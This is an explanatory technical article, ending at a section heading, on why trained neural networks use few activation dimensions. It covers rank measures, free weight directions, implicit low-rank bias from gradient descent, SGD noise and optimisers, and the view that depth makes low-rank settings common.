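# Low-rank bias and neural collapse: why trained networks use few dimensions

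## What low-dimensional activations are and why they leave weights free

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer has a fixed number of units called neurons, and each neuron takes a numerical value for each input. The list of these values is the layer's activation for that input. A layer of 512 neurons therefore represents each input as a vector of 512 numbers, or a point in 512-dimensional space. The points for a large set of inputs could spread through all 512 dimensions, but in trained networks they often stay close to a flat subspace with far fewer.

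Researchers discuss this under several names. Low-rank bias is a tendency of training to reach solutions of lower rank (a count of dimensions, defined below) than fitting the data requires. Neural collapse is a more extreme state that some classifiers approach, in which all inputs of one class produce the same activation. Both are relevant to why networks with far more adjustable numbers than training examples still do well on new examples. They also matter for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internals which algorithm it runs, because dimensions that no input uses leave some of the network's adjustable numbers free to take any value.

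### Layers, weights and training

A table of numbers, the weight matrix W, connects each layer to the next. Each row of the table belongs to one neuron of the next layer. That neuron multiplies the incoming values f₁, f₂, … by the weights in its row and adds up the products:

pᵢ = Wᵢ₁f₁ + Wᵢ₂f₂ + …

The sum pᵢ is the neuron's preactivation. A nonlinear function converts it into the neuron's activation. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, to each sum. Treating the bias as one more weight, attached to an extra neuron whose value is always 1, simplifies the algebra. The activation of the last hidden layer, just before the output weights, is called the embedding.

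Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training data. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Practitioners often add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which also shrinks each weight slightly towards zero at every step unless the gradient from the data offsets it.

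Much of the theory concerns a simplified model, the deep linear network. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) defines it as a network that multiplies its input by several weight matrices in succession, with no nonlinearity in between. A single matrix, the product of them all, would compute the same function. But gradient descent updates each matrix separately, which can lead to a different solution than training a single matrix directly.

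### Counting the dimensions in use

The number of dimensions a layer uses on a set of inputs is the rank of its Gram matrix. This matrix has one row and one column per neuron, and the entry for each pair of neurons is the product of their activations, averaged over the inputs. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in activation space, often called principal components, and each eigenvalue is the mean square of the activations along one of them. If an eigenvalue is zero, the activations have no component in that direction for any input in the set. The rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues.

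A second table, with one row and one column per input, is also called a Gram matrix. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use this version in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, after scaling every embedding to length one so that each entry is the cosine of the angle between two inputs' embeddings. Without the scaling, the two tables have the same nonzero eigenvalues, up to a constant factor, and therefore the same rank. Below, "Gram matrix" means the table between neurons unless noted otherwise.

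In practice, rank is nearly always full, because rounding errors and the noise of training leave small values where zeros should be. Huh and colleagues often found full rank in the weight matrices they trained. The usual remedy is to count values below a threshold as zero, but there is no agreed threshold, and Huh and colleagues report that the measured rank changes drastically with the choice. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) discards only principal components below 10⁻¹⁵, which removes little more than rounding error. Huh and colleagues tried a threshold of 0.01 on the singular values, after dividing each by their sum. For a matrix of activations, the singular values are, up to a constant factor, the square roots of the eigenvalues above. This threshold works for a layer of 32 neurons, but in a layer with more than a hundred equal singular values,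 each one would fall below it and the measured rank would be zero.

Two recent papers give very different estimates of how many dimensions a Llama model's activations use. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, reports a rank of 57 at one depth and 59 at another, out of 4,096 dimensions. It counts every singular value of the covariance matrix above a fixed threshold of 0.01. But the data came from 200 prompts, and if each prompt supplies one vector, the rank cannot exceed 200 whatever the model does. (The same table puts the unused share at about 94 per cent, but a rank of 57 out of 4,096 would leave 98.6 per cent unused.) *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses 10 million vectors for each type of activation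 from another Llama model. It reports that about 90 per cent of the dimensions are in use in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. The models may differ somewhat, but probably not by that much. The sample size and the choice of measure are likelier explanations.

Wang and colleagues used a measure that needs no threshold. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed it in 2007 for problems in signal processing. Divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, so that the results p₁, p₂, … add up to one like probabilities. Compute their entropy, then exponentiate:

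H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), effective rank = e^H

The result is a continuous number. It is never below 1 and never above the ordinary rank, and it equals the rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Multiplying every activation by the same constant does not alter it. Here are two short spectra:

| Singular values | Rank | Entropy H | Effective rank | Effective rank from squared values |
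|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.69 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 8, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 0.64 | 1.89 | 1.17 |

The shares in the second row are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. This matrix has a higher rank than the one above it but a lower effective rank, because one direction accounts for most of the total.

Published figures for effective rank are not directly comparable. Some papers leave out the exponentiation and report H itself. Huh and colleagues do this "for convenience", and the horizontal axes of their first plots run from 1.0 to 2.2. A value of 2.2 there means about nine dimensions, since e^2.2 is about 9. Papers also differ in whether they apply the formula to singular values or to eigenvalues, which for activations are the squares of the singular values. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, a 2024 paper on models of neural circuits, uses eigenvalues. Squaring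 makes the large values dominate, as the last column of the table shows. Huh and colleagues apply the formula to a Gram matrix between inputs, whose singular values are already squares, so they would have found more than nine dimensions if they had used the embeddings directly. The 2024 paper also compares effective rank with the participation ratio, 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …), which is common in neuroscience. The two agree when K eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Otherwise the participation ratio is smaller; for the squared values in the second row it is 1.06.

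Even with ample data, the number of dimensions depends on the purpose of the count. Wang and colleagues studied the output of the attention block, the component that moves information between word positions, and found an effective rank of about 60 per cent of the full width. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 74.7 per cent of the singular values exceeded one hundredth of the largest. But 39.1 per cent of the dimensions were enough to restore more than 99 per cent of the performance that the model loses when the attention output is deleted.

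### From dependent activations to free weights

When a layer's activations leave some dimensions unused, the weights that read from it can change in some directions without affecting the next layer's preactivations. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the third always equals the sum of the first two, so their values are a, b and a + b. This layer feeds two neurons, the first of which has weights (2, 5, 1). Its preactivation is 2a + 5b + (a + b) = 3a + 6b. The weights (3, 6, 0) and (0, 3, 3) give the same result. In general, adding (t, t, −t) to the weights changes the preactivation by ta + tb − t(a + b) = 0. The second neuron's weights can change in the same way, with a different t. So of the six independent directions in which the weights can move, two are free and the other four change the preactivations.

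This complicates interpretability. With weights (3, 6, 0), the third neuron appears to have no influence on its successor. With (0, 3, 3), the first neuron appears to have none, even though the two networks behave identically on the data.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive the general rule from the chain rule of calculus. Consider how output yₖ responds to the weight Wᵢⱼ. The weight acts only through the preactivation pᵢ, and there it multiplies fⱼ. Hence

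∂yₖ/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂yₖ/∂pᵢ) · fⱼ

The first factor is an entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a later layer's values with respect to an earlier layer's. The second is an activation. Suppose the activations satisfy a linear dependence, c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … = 0, on every input in the data, and row i of the weight matrix moves in the direction (c₁, c₂, …). The derivative of yₖ in that direction is the sum of its derivatives with respect to the weights in the row, each multiplied by the matching c. Every term contains the same Jacobian entry, so the sum is that entry times c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …, which is zero.

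This argument applies to each row separately, and the matrix has one row for each neuron in the next layer, so each dependence frees as many directions as the next layer has neurons. Steps of any length in these directions leave the preactivations unchanged because the preactivations are linear in the weights. Without that linearity, a zero derivative would guarantee this only for very small steps.

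The number of free directions grows quickly with width. Suppose that a layer of 512 neurons has activations in a 100-dimensional subspace and feeds another layer of 512. The activations obey 412 independent dependences, and each frees 512 directions in the weight matrix. In total, 210,944 of the matrix's 262,144 directions are free, or about 80 per cent. The network's behaviour on the data depends on the remaining 51,200.

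The same reasoning applies to biases. A neuron that has the value 3 on every input is three times the constant neuron, so its outgoing weights can change freely if the biases compensate. A direction in which the activations never vary is therefore free even if their constant value there is not zero, so subtracting the average activation before computing the Gram matrix, as many authors do, does no harm.

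This freedom holds only for a given set of inputs. If a new input gives the third neuron in the small example a value other than a + b, the rows (3, 6, 0) and (0, 3, 3) yield different results, so it matters which weights training produced. Gradient descent alone does not move the weights along a free direction, because the loss is flat there. As long as the dependence holds, the weights keep whatever component their random starting values gave them in that direction. Weight decay shrinks this component. Starting from (2, 5, 1), it would lead to (0, 3, 3), reducing the sum of squares from 30 to 18, the lowest of any equivalent row. Bushnaq and colleagues see this as a benefit, because a network with fully decayed weights does not respond when a new input varies in a direction in which the training data never varied.

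### When the variance is small but not zero

In most layers, the dependences between activations are only approximate. We can still estimate how far a weight can move by rotating the layer's coordinates so that the principal components become the axes. If the activations along one axis have root-mean-square size s, changing a weight attached to that axis by Δ shifts the next preactivation by about Δs. If the output responds to the preactivation roughly one for one, the mean squared change in the output is about Δ²s². If we tolerate a mean squared change of ε, the weight can therefore move by about √ε/s.

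If ε is 0.0001, then √ε is 0.01. Along an axis with s = 0.5, the weight can move by 0.02, so it is effectively fixed. Along an axis with s = 0.001, it can move by 10, which is larger than most weights in most networks. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore set the threshold at s = √ε and count the weights on any axis below it as free, again one for each neuron in the next layer.

This gives the threshold a meaning beyond numerical convention. It also shows that a low effective rank does not imply free weights. For example, the spectrum 8, 1, 1, 0 has an effective rank of 1.89, but the second and third directions may lie far above √ε, leaving only the fourth free. Effective rank depends only on the directions' relative sizes, whereas whether a direction is free depends on its absolute size and on how strongly the later layers respond to it. A fall in effective rank during an experiment therefore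 does not by itself show that more weights have become free.

Bushnaq and colleagues turn the rule into a count for a whole network using ideas from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. They define a behavioural loss, which is the average squared difference, over the training data, between the outputs of the network with altered weights and those of the original. They use it instead of the training loss because two networks can have equal training loss and still compute different functions. Then they ask what volume of weight settings keeps the behavioural loss below ε.

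Suppose a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε. If the loss were w₁² alone, with w₂ free within some fixed range, they would form a strip whose area shrinks only as √ε. Only weights that affect the loss contribute a factor of √ε, so with N weights, N_free of them free, the volume scales as ε to the power (N − N_free)/2. That exponent is the learning coefficient. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it for the neighbourhood of a single solution, so it can be applied to one particular trained network. Bushnaq and colleagues call twice the learning coefficient the effective parameter count.

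In Watanabe's theory, ε goes to zero, so only exact freedom in the weights affects the effective parameter count. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the tolerance ε finite, so the count depends on it. Their toy example has one weight and the loss c²w² + w⁴, with small c. When ε is well above c⁴, the fourth-power term dominates, the permitted interval for w grows as the fourth root of ε, and the effective parameter count is one half. When ε is well below c⁴, the quadratic term dominates and the count rises to one. They leave open how to choose ε for a real network. One of their suggestions is to base it on the differences between networks trained on the same task from different random starting points.

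### Other sources of freedom

Weights can also be free when the activations are not linearly dependent. In a deep linear network, for example, you can insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between any two adjacent weight matrices and absorb one into each, without changing the product. If the weight matrices have full rank and the layer between them has 512 neurons, this gives 512² = 262,144 free directions, even if the activations fill all 512 dimensions.

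ReLU networks retain a little of this freedom. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so each neuron has one free direction. Hitchcock and Hoogland distinguish such symmetries, which hold for every setting of the weights, from freedoms that arise only in certain regions or on certain data. A ReLU neuron that never switches on provides the second kind of freedom. Its outgoing weights can take any value because they multiply zero, and its incoming weights can change until the neuron switches on. Bushnaq and colleagues add two more sources of freedom. When the Jacobians rather than the activations are linearly dependent, some directions are flat to second order, though perhaps not to higher orders. When several ReLU neurons switch on for exactly the same inputs, they act together like part of a linear network and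 regain some of its freedom.

*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how large the total is in small networks. They trained ReLU networks with a single hidden layer of 3 to 20 neurons to imitate a fixed random network with ten. They ranked the directions in weight space by their effect on the outputs, rebuilt each network using only the top-ranked directions, and counted how many were needed to recover a given level of performance. Each added neuron brings 21 parameters, but it raised the required number of directions by 10.8 up to the width of the imitated network and by only 1.7 beyond it. Almost all the extra parameters beyond that width were therefore close to free. Weight decay cannot explain this, because the training didn't use it.

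In the same measurement on images of handwritten digits, the required number instead grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count, though it remained a small fraction of it. The digit experiments also show that a small data set can by itself leave weights free. The widest network had 152,970 parameters, and Matveev and colleagues compared its ten outputs on 10,000 images. This gave 100,000 output values to preserve, so at least 52,970 directions in weight space had to be flat to second order, regardless of the network's structure.

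Their method counts directions regardless of their origin, so it doesn't show how much of the freedom comes from low-dimensional activations and how much from everything else. Understanding low-rank bias also requires knowing what makes activations low-dimensional. The candidates are gradient descent itself, the depth of the network, weight decay and, in classifiers, the collapse of each class onto its mean. The remaining questions are which of these is at work in the networks people actually train, and whether it is also the source of the freedom in their weights.

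## The view that gradient descent itself favours low rank

When many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well and no penalty favours one over another, which one training reaches depends on the path it takes from the starting weights. The case that this path leads to low rank is strongest for linear networks, where the mathematics is simple enough to follow each singular value through training. The case is patchier for nonlinear networks.

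### Recovering a matrix from a few measurements

Much of the theory comes from matrix completion, the problem of filling in a matrix's missing entries. For example, a film service has a table of ratings with a row for each viewer and a column for each film, and most of the entries are missing. Infinitely many tables agree with the known ratings. If viewers' tastes depend on only a few factors, the true table has low rank, so a method that picks a low-rank table will predict the missing ratings well. In a more general version, matrix sensing, each known value is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries.

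Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, tried to recover symmetric 50 × 50 matrices of rank 2 from 300 measurements. Such a matrix has 1,275 independent entries, so the measurements leave most of it undetermined. Gradient descent on the entries gave a poor reconstruction. The researchers then wrote the unknown matrix as X = UUᵀ, with U also 50 × 50, and applied gradient descent to U. With small steps and a starting point close to zero, this recovered the matrix well, even though the substitution puts no limit on the rank of X.

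Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, as the steps and the starting values shrink towards zero, this procedure always finds the matching matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. It is a common substitute for rank because minimising it tends to set small singular values to zero. They proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. In that case, training multiplies the starting matrix on both sides by an exponential, so the directions with the largest exponents dominate when the starting values are tiny.

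Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, replaced the two factors with a product of up to four, which makes the problem equivalent to training a deep linear network. They extended the proof for commuting measurements to any number of factors, so if the conjecture were the whole story, depth should make no difference. Their experiments on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 contradicted this. With many observed entries, every method found the true matrix. With few, gradient descent reached solutions with a lower effective rank and a *higher* nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, and the difference was larger with three factors than with two. (Four gave the same results as three.)

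In Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, the conflict between norm and rank takes its simplest form. The task is to complete a 2 × 2 matrix whose top row is (x, 1) and whose bottom row is (1, 0), with x unknown. The determinant is −1 for every x, so the rank is always 2 and the two singular values always multiply to 1. But their relative sizes depend on x:

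| Missing entry x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.099 | 10.2 | 1.06 |

Keeping any norm small requires a bounded x, whereas lowering the effective rank towards 1 requires x to grow without limit. Razin and Cohen prove that x grows without limit as the loss goes to zero, provided the product of the factors starts with a positive determinant, as it does half the time under common random initializations. Gradient flow cannot change the determinant's sign, so the product of the two diagonal entries must stay larger than the product of the two off-diagonal ones. Training pushes the off-diagonal entries towards 1 and the bottom-right entry towards 0, so x, the top-left entry, must grow in absolute value. Once every known entry is within 0.01 of its target, the absolute value of x must exceed 0.99²/0.01, or about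 98.

The example shows that no norm can describe what gradient descent minimises in general. It is less convincing as evidence of a preference for low rank, because the sign of the determinant forces the entry outwards, and the theorem does not cover the other half of starting points. It also does not strictly refute the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues, which applies only when training converges to a finite matrix. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) gave a counterexample to the conjecture in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*.

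### How fast each singular value grows

If gradient descent does not minimise a norm, we have to look at its path. Let W = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁ be the product of N factors, and let G be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to W, so that G is the direction in which the data pull the product. Write Aⱼ for the product of the factors after the jth and Bⱼ for the product of those before it. By the chain rule, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) changes the jth factor at the rate AⱼᵀGBⱼᵀ. The product therefore changes at the rate

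dW/dt = A₁A₁ᵀ G B₁ᵀB₁ + … + A_N A_Nᵀ G B_NᵀB_N

Suppose the factors are balanced at the start, which means that Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ for every neighbouring pair. This holds approximately when all the starting weights are close to zero, and gradient flow preserves it. In a balanced product, all factors have the same nonzero singular values and their singular vectors line up, so a singular value σ of the product corresponds to a singular value s = σ^(1/N) in each factor.

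Let u and v be the left and right singular vectors that belong to σ. The matrix AⱼAⱼᵀ multiplies u by s^(2(N−j)), once for each pass through the N − j later factors and back. In the same way, BⱼᵀBⱼ multiplies v by s^(2(j−1)). The exponents add up to 2(N − 1) whatever j is, so all N terms of the sum make the same contribution:

dσ/dt = N · σ^(2 − 2/N) · uᵀGv

The vectors u and v also rotate during training, but because they keep unit length, their rotation adds no term to this equation. Arora and colleagues derived the equation for a broad class of smooth losses, including the usual classification losses.

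The last factor, uᵀGv, is the pull of the data in this direction. The middle one depends only on how large the singular value already is. With an equal pull of 1 on two singular values, the speeds are:

| Factors N | Speed at σ = 0.1 | Speed at σ = 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.139 | 0.0065 | 21.5 |

Gradient descent on a single matrix has no bias toward low rank. With more factors, the larger value grows faster than the smaller one, and the ratio approaches 100 as the number of factors, N, increases.

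Unequal pulls have an even stronger effect. Suppose two singular values both start at 0.001 and the data pull one half as hard as the other. When the stronger one reaches 1, the weaker one has reached 0.50 with one factor, 0.032 with two and 0.006 with three. With three factors, the weaker one stays below 0.008 however large the stronger one becomes.

When Arora and colleagues trained on 10,000 film ratings from the MovieLens data set, the singular values stayed near zero for a while and then rose quickly. The rise was more abrupt with more factors.

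The effect is milder in the activations between the factors, which are what matter for interpretability. In the example with three factors, the product's singular values end at 1 and 0.006. Each factor's singular values are the cube roots of these, 1 and 0.18. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the first hidden layer's activations along the weaker direction are therefore 18 per cent as large as those along the stronger one. So a network can compute a function very close to rank 1 while its hidden layers still visibly use a second dimension.

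### Why the starting weights must be small

The argument depends on where training starts. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a two-factor case in which every entry of the target matrix is known. If the target has singular value μ in some direction, the pull is μ − σ, and the growth equation becomes dσ/dt = 2σ(μ − σ). Each singular value follows an S-shaped curve from its starting value α to μ. When α is small, the singular value stays near zero until about time ln(1/α)/(2μ), then rises sharply.

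If the target matrix has singular values 4, 2 and 1, and those of the learned matrix all start at one millionth, they reach half their final size at times 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9. At time 5, they are 4.00, 1.99 and 0.02, so the learned matrix is almost exactly rank 2. If they start at 0.1 instead, the halfway times are 0.46, 0.74 and 1.10, and the rises overlap. When the second value is halfway up, the three are 3.6, 1.0 and 0.3, and the matrix never passes through a clear low-rank stage.

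In this case gradient flow eventually learns all three components because fitting the data requires them. The rank stays low only if a low-rank matrix can fit the data, so that the pull on the remaining singular values disappears before they have grown. Li and colleagues describe this process as an algorithm called greedy low-rank learning. Starting from the zero matrix, it adds a tiny rank-1 matrix in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, then trains at rank 1 until progress stops. If the loss is at its minimum, the algorithm ends. Otherwise it adds a component in the next best direction, trains at rank 2, and so on.

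Under some technical assumptions, they show that gradient flow from an infinitely small start follows the same trajectory. Near each stopping point, the new directions grow exponentially at different rates. If they all start small enough, the fastest-growing one is much larger than the rest by the time any of them noticeably affects the loss. The algorithm never revises earlier steps, so it is a heuristic for finding low rank and can miss the lowest rank that fits.

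How small the starting weights must be depends on the number of factors. With two, the waiting time grows as the logarithm of 1/α, so reducing the starting size α from 0.001 to 0.000001 only doubles the gap between two jumps. With three, the growth equation makes the wait proportional to the cube root of 1/α, so the same reduction makes it ten times longer. This fits Li and colleagues' conclusion that deeper products show the greedy pattern at more realistic starting sizes. It also fits Arora and colleagues' finding that shrinking the starting weights further changed their results with two factors but not with three.

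### From linear to nonlinear networks

Practical networks have nonlinearities, and one of the clearest negative results comes from a small ReLU network in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2023). The network has two hidden neurons and two outputs, and is trained on two examples. The inputs are unit vectors between 90 and 180 degrees apart, and the target vectors are linearly independent. A first weight matrix of rank 1 can fit these examples by giving the two neurons exactly opposite weights, so that each responds to only one of the inputs.

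Gradient flow never ends at this solution when the starting weights are small. A neuron that is active on only one input moves only along that input, because the other input contributes nothing to its gradient. If training reaches zero loss, the two neurons' weight vectors end less than 180 degrees apart, and the matrix has rank 2. Timor and colleagues also ran 288 simulations. Of the 79 that reached a loss below 0.0001, none came close to low rank.

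This counts against a general bias towards low-rank *weights*, but it is little evidence about activations, because the two targets are linearly independent and the hidden activations must therefore span two dimensions in any network that fits them. This includes the network with a rank-1 weight matrix.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which gradient flow leads to low-rank activations. The network has one hidden ReLU layer of unlimited width and is trained on two classes of data. A simple threshold on one input coordinate separates the classes, while the other coordinates can separate them only with more complicated boundaries. The coordinates vary independently within each class. Under some technical conditions, if gradient flow converges, every hidden neuron depends only on the simple coordinate, no matter how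 many others carry usable information. Each neuron then has either a positive or a negative weight on that coordinate, and neurons with the same sign are of a single type, so the activations of an infinitely wide layer occupy at most two dimensions.

The scale of the starting weights matters here too. The proof assumes the rich regime, in which the hidden weights move far enough to learn new features. In the lazy regime, which results from a different starting scale, they barely move, and the hidden layer keeps most of its random structure.

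*Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon* (Le and Jegelka, 2022) extends the balance argument to deeper networks that end in several linear layers and have a single output. During training, the singular values of neighbouring linear layers match up to a constant fixed at the start. The output layer is a single row of weights, so it has rank 1. Under the logistic loss, a standard loss for classifiers, the weights keep growing after the network classifies every training example correctly, and the constant becomes negligible by comparison. All the final linear layers then approach rank 1. The proof assumes that the weights eventually stop changing sign.

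The layer-by-layer argument fails at the first ReLU layer. Le and Jegelka show that the matching holds for groups of neurons that switch on for the same inputs, but not in general for a full ReLU layer. The low rank also depends largely on the network having a single output, since the same matching would permit rank 10 with ten outputs.

Timor and colleagues prove two positive theorems that cover deep ReLU networks with one output. Suppose a network of k layers can fit the data with every layer's Frobenius norm (the square root of its sum of squared weights) at most B, and a deeper network of K layers fits the data with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. In the deeper network, the ratio of a layer's largest singular value to its Frobenius norm averages at least (1/B)^(k/K) across the layers. The ratio equals 1 only for a matrix of rank 1. With k = 3 and B = 4, the bound is 0.5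 for 6 layers and 0.87 for 30. Intuitively, the largest singular values must average at least 1 for a signal of size 1 to get through the network, while in a deep network the smallest-weight solution needs Frobenius norms only slightly above 1.

But nobody has shown that gradient flow on the squared loss tends towards the smallest weights. Weight decay does push in that direction, so this theorem is better support for the weight decay view. The second theorem, on two-class problems with the logistic loss, comes closer to supporting the view that gradient descent alone is enough. There the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of a similar problem, finding the smallest weights that classify every example with a fixed margin. At the best solution of that problem, the average ratio is at least about 0.71 in very deep networks, but gradient flow may converge to a worse stationary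 point.

### Smooth activation functions

Recent work suggests that gradient descent's bias towards low rank may be weaker in ReLU networks than in networks with smooth activations. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks that differed only in their activation function, three with smooth functions (ELU, GELU and SiLU) and three with functions that have a kink at zero (ReLU and two variants). The inputs had 32 dimensions and belonged to 4 classes. In the smooth networks, each weight matrix changed mostly along a few singular directions, and the middle 24 of the first layer's 32 directions moved very slowly. In the ReLU networks, those 24 directions moved noticeably more.

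The form of the gradient explains why smooth activation functions and ReLU behave differently. With C outputs, the error signal that reaches the hidden layer has rank at most C. Backpropagation then multiplies each entry of this signal by the slope of the activation function at the corresponding neuron and input. When the weights are small, a smooth function has nearly the same slope at every neuron and input, so the gradient stays close to rank C. The slope of ReLU is 0 or 1 depending on the sign of its input, however small that input is, and multiplying by this irregular pattern of 0s and 1s can raise the rank.

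The main theorem covers two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained, using the squared loss. It assumes that the inputs have equal variance in all directions and that the starting weight matrix is a small multiple of an orthogonal one. Xu and colleagues identify a subspace of 2C dimensions from the starting weights and the first gradient alone, and bound how much each step can change the weights outside it. In experiments with four-layer networks, almost all of the change in each hidden weight matrix occurred inside the corresponding subspace.

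They also built networks confined to these subspaces. For Fashion MNIST, a set of small images of clothing in 10 classes, the full network had four layers of weights, a width of 784, and about 1.85 million weights. The confined version had an inner width of 20 and about 40,400 weights, yet its test loss and accuracy were nearly identical to the full network's throughout training. A version confined to 20 random directions stalled at a clearly worse solution.

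On CIFAR-10 photographs, they replaced the last layers of the image classifier VGG-16 in the same way. The result nearly matched the full version when the whole model was trained, but fell 5 to 10 percentage points short when the earlier layers were frozen. These last runs used weight decay, so they do not isolate the effect of gradient descent.

Low-rank changes to the weights do not make the weights themselves low-rank, because the matrix stays close to its starting value outside the subspace where training changes it most. In the four-layer experiments, that starting value was 0.1 times an orthogonal matrix. Directions that training barely changes still pass some of the input to the next layer, so the activations are low-dimensional only to the extent that the starting weights were small. The linear theory has the same condition.

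### Gradient noise

The theorems above assume that every step uses the gradient on the full data set. Most training instead uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and so adds noise to every step. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, argue that this noise is itself a cause of low rank.

The argument begins with regions of weight space that SGD cannot leave once it enters them. If all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, their gradients are zero on every batch, provided the activation function maps zero to zero. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. A dead neuron contributes nothing, and two identical neurons have linearly dependent activations, so in both cases the layer uses fewer dimensions and the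 next layer's weights can change in some ways without affecting its output.

Noise can also pull the weights towards these regions from outside. Near such a region, the noise is proportional to the distance from it, so each step multiplies that distance by a random factor. For example, if a weight grows or shrinks by 50 per cent with equal probability at each step, its average stays constant, but one step up and one step down leave it at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its former size. Over many steps, its typical value goes to zero. For a single weight, Chen and colleagues derive an exact condition: the region attracts the weight if L″ + D″/2 is positive there, where L″ is the curvature of the loss and D″ measures how quickly the noise grows with distance. With enough noise, SGD can therefore settle at a local maximum of the loss.

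In a linear network with two factors, gradient flow without noise eventually learns every component of the data with a nonzero singular value. SGD with learning rate η and noise of strength ζ never learns components with singular values below ηζ²/2, under assumptions that let each component evolve separately. If η is 0.1 and ζ is 2, the threshold is 0.2. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 lowers the threshold to 0.02, but the network's weights for components between 0.02 and 0.2 have by then shrunk so much that they take a long time to recover. Weak components often reflect noise in the training data, so this delay can improve performance on new examples.

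In 2023, Chen and colleagues looked for the effect in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, with GELU in place of ReLU. After training, several layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, as the theory predicts. Training longer at a high initial rate also left fewer. It raised test accuracy after the rate was cut, even though accuracy had stopped improving before the cut.

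The number of independent neurons changed with batch size in complicated ways, although in theory smaller batches should act like higher learning rates, because the noise depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Weight decay also shrinks neurons that contribute little, so a count of vanishing neurons is evidence for the effect of gradient noise only in runs without weight decay.

### Muon and other optimisers

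If low rank arises because gradient steps amplify strong directions, changing the step should change the rank. This amplification cannot be the only cause, because Huh and colleagues found low-rank solutions even with optimisers that use no gradients. Muon, which does use gradients, is a natural test of whether amplification contributes. It replaces the update to each weight matrix with one that has the same singular vectors but roughly equal singular values, so directions with a weak gradient change about as fast as those with a strong one.

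An idealised calculation for two balanced factors and the target with singular values 4, 2 and 1 shows how much this could matter. If Muon equalises every update exactly, each factor's singular values all grow at the same constant speed. They have to reach the square roots of the target's singular values, which are 2, 1.41 and 1, so the smallest component is complete first and the largest last. The product never passes through a low-rank stage, however small the starting weights are. If the data only partly determine the matrix, components that plain gradient descent would have left near zero could grow along with the rest.

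Xu and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect when they trained deep networks on synthetic data with SGD, Adam (which rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients) and Muon. Under all three, most of the change in the weights stayed within the predicted subspaces, though less of it did under Adam and Muon than under SGD. Most of the change stayed there even under Muon probably in part because equalising the singular values cannot create movement in a direction where the gradient is exactly zero, and with few outputs and smooth activation functions the gradient is close to zero in most directions.

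In these small networks, Muon reduced the concentration of the updates but did not eliminate it. Xu and colleagues tracked only the weights. Muon's effect on the activations could be larger or smaller, because their rank also depends on the starting weights and the nonlinearity.

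## The view that depth makes low-rank solutions more common

Huh and colleagues conjectured in a 2021 preprint that a larger share of all possible weight settings gives low-rank embeddings in deeper networks. If so, almost any method of choosing weights would probably arrive at one of these settings. They see this as a complement to theories of gradient descent, which describe the path that training takes through weight space. They claim only that the embeddings are simple, not that the network's overall function is.

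Researchers can measure how common low-rank networks are by drawing weights at random. But training has to find weights that fit the data, which are a tiny minority of all settings and may not resemble the rest. The evidence that random networks tend to have low rank is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this tendency explains low rank in trained networks.

### Low rank before training

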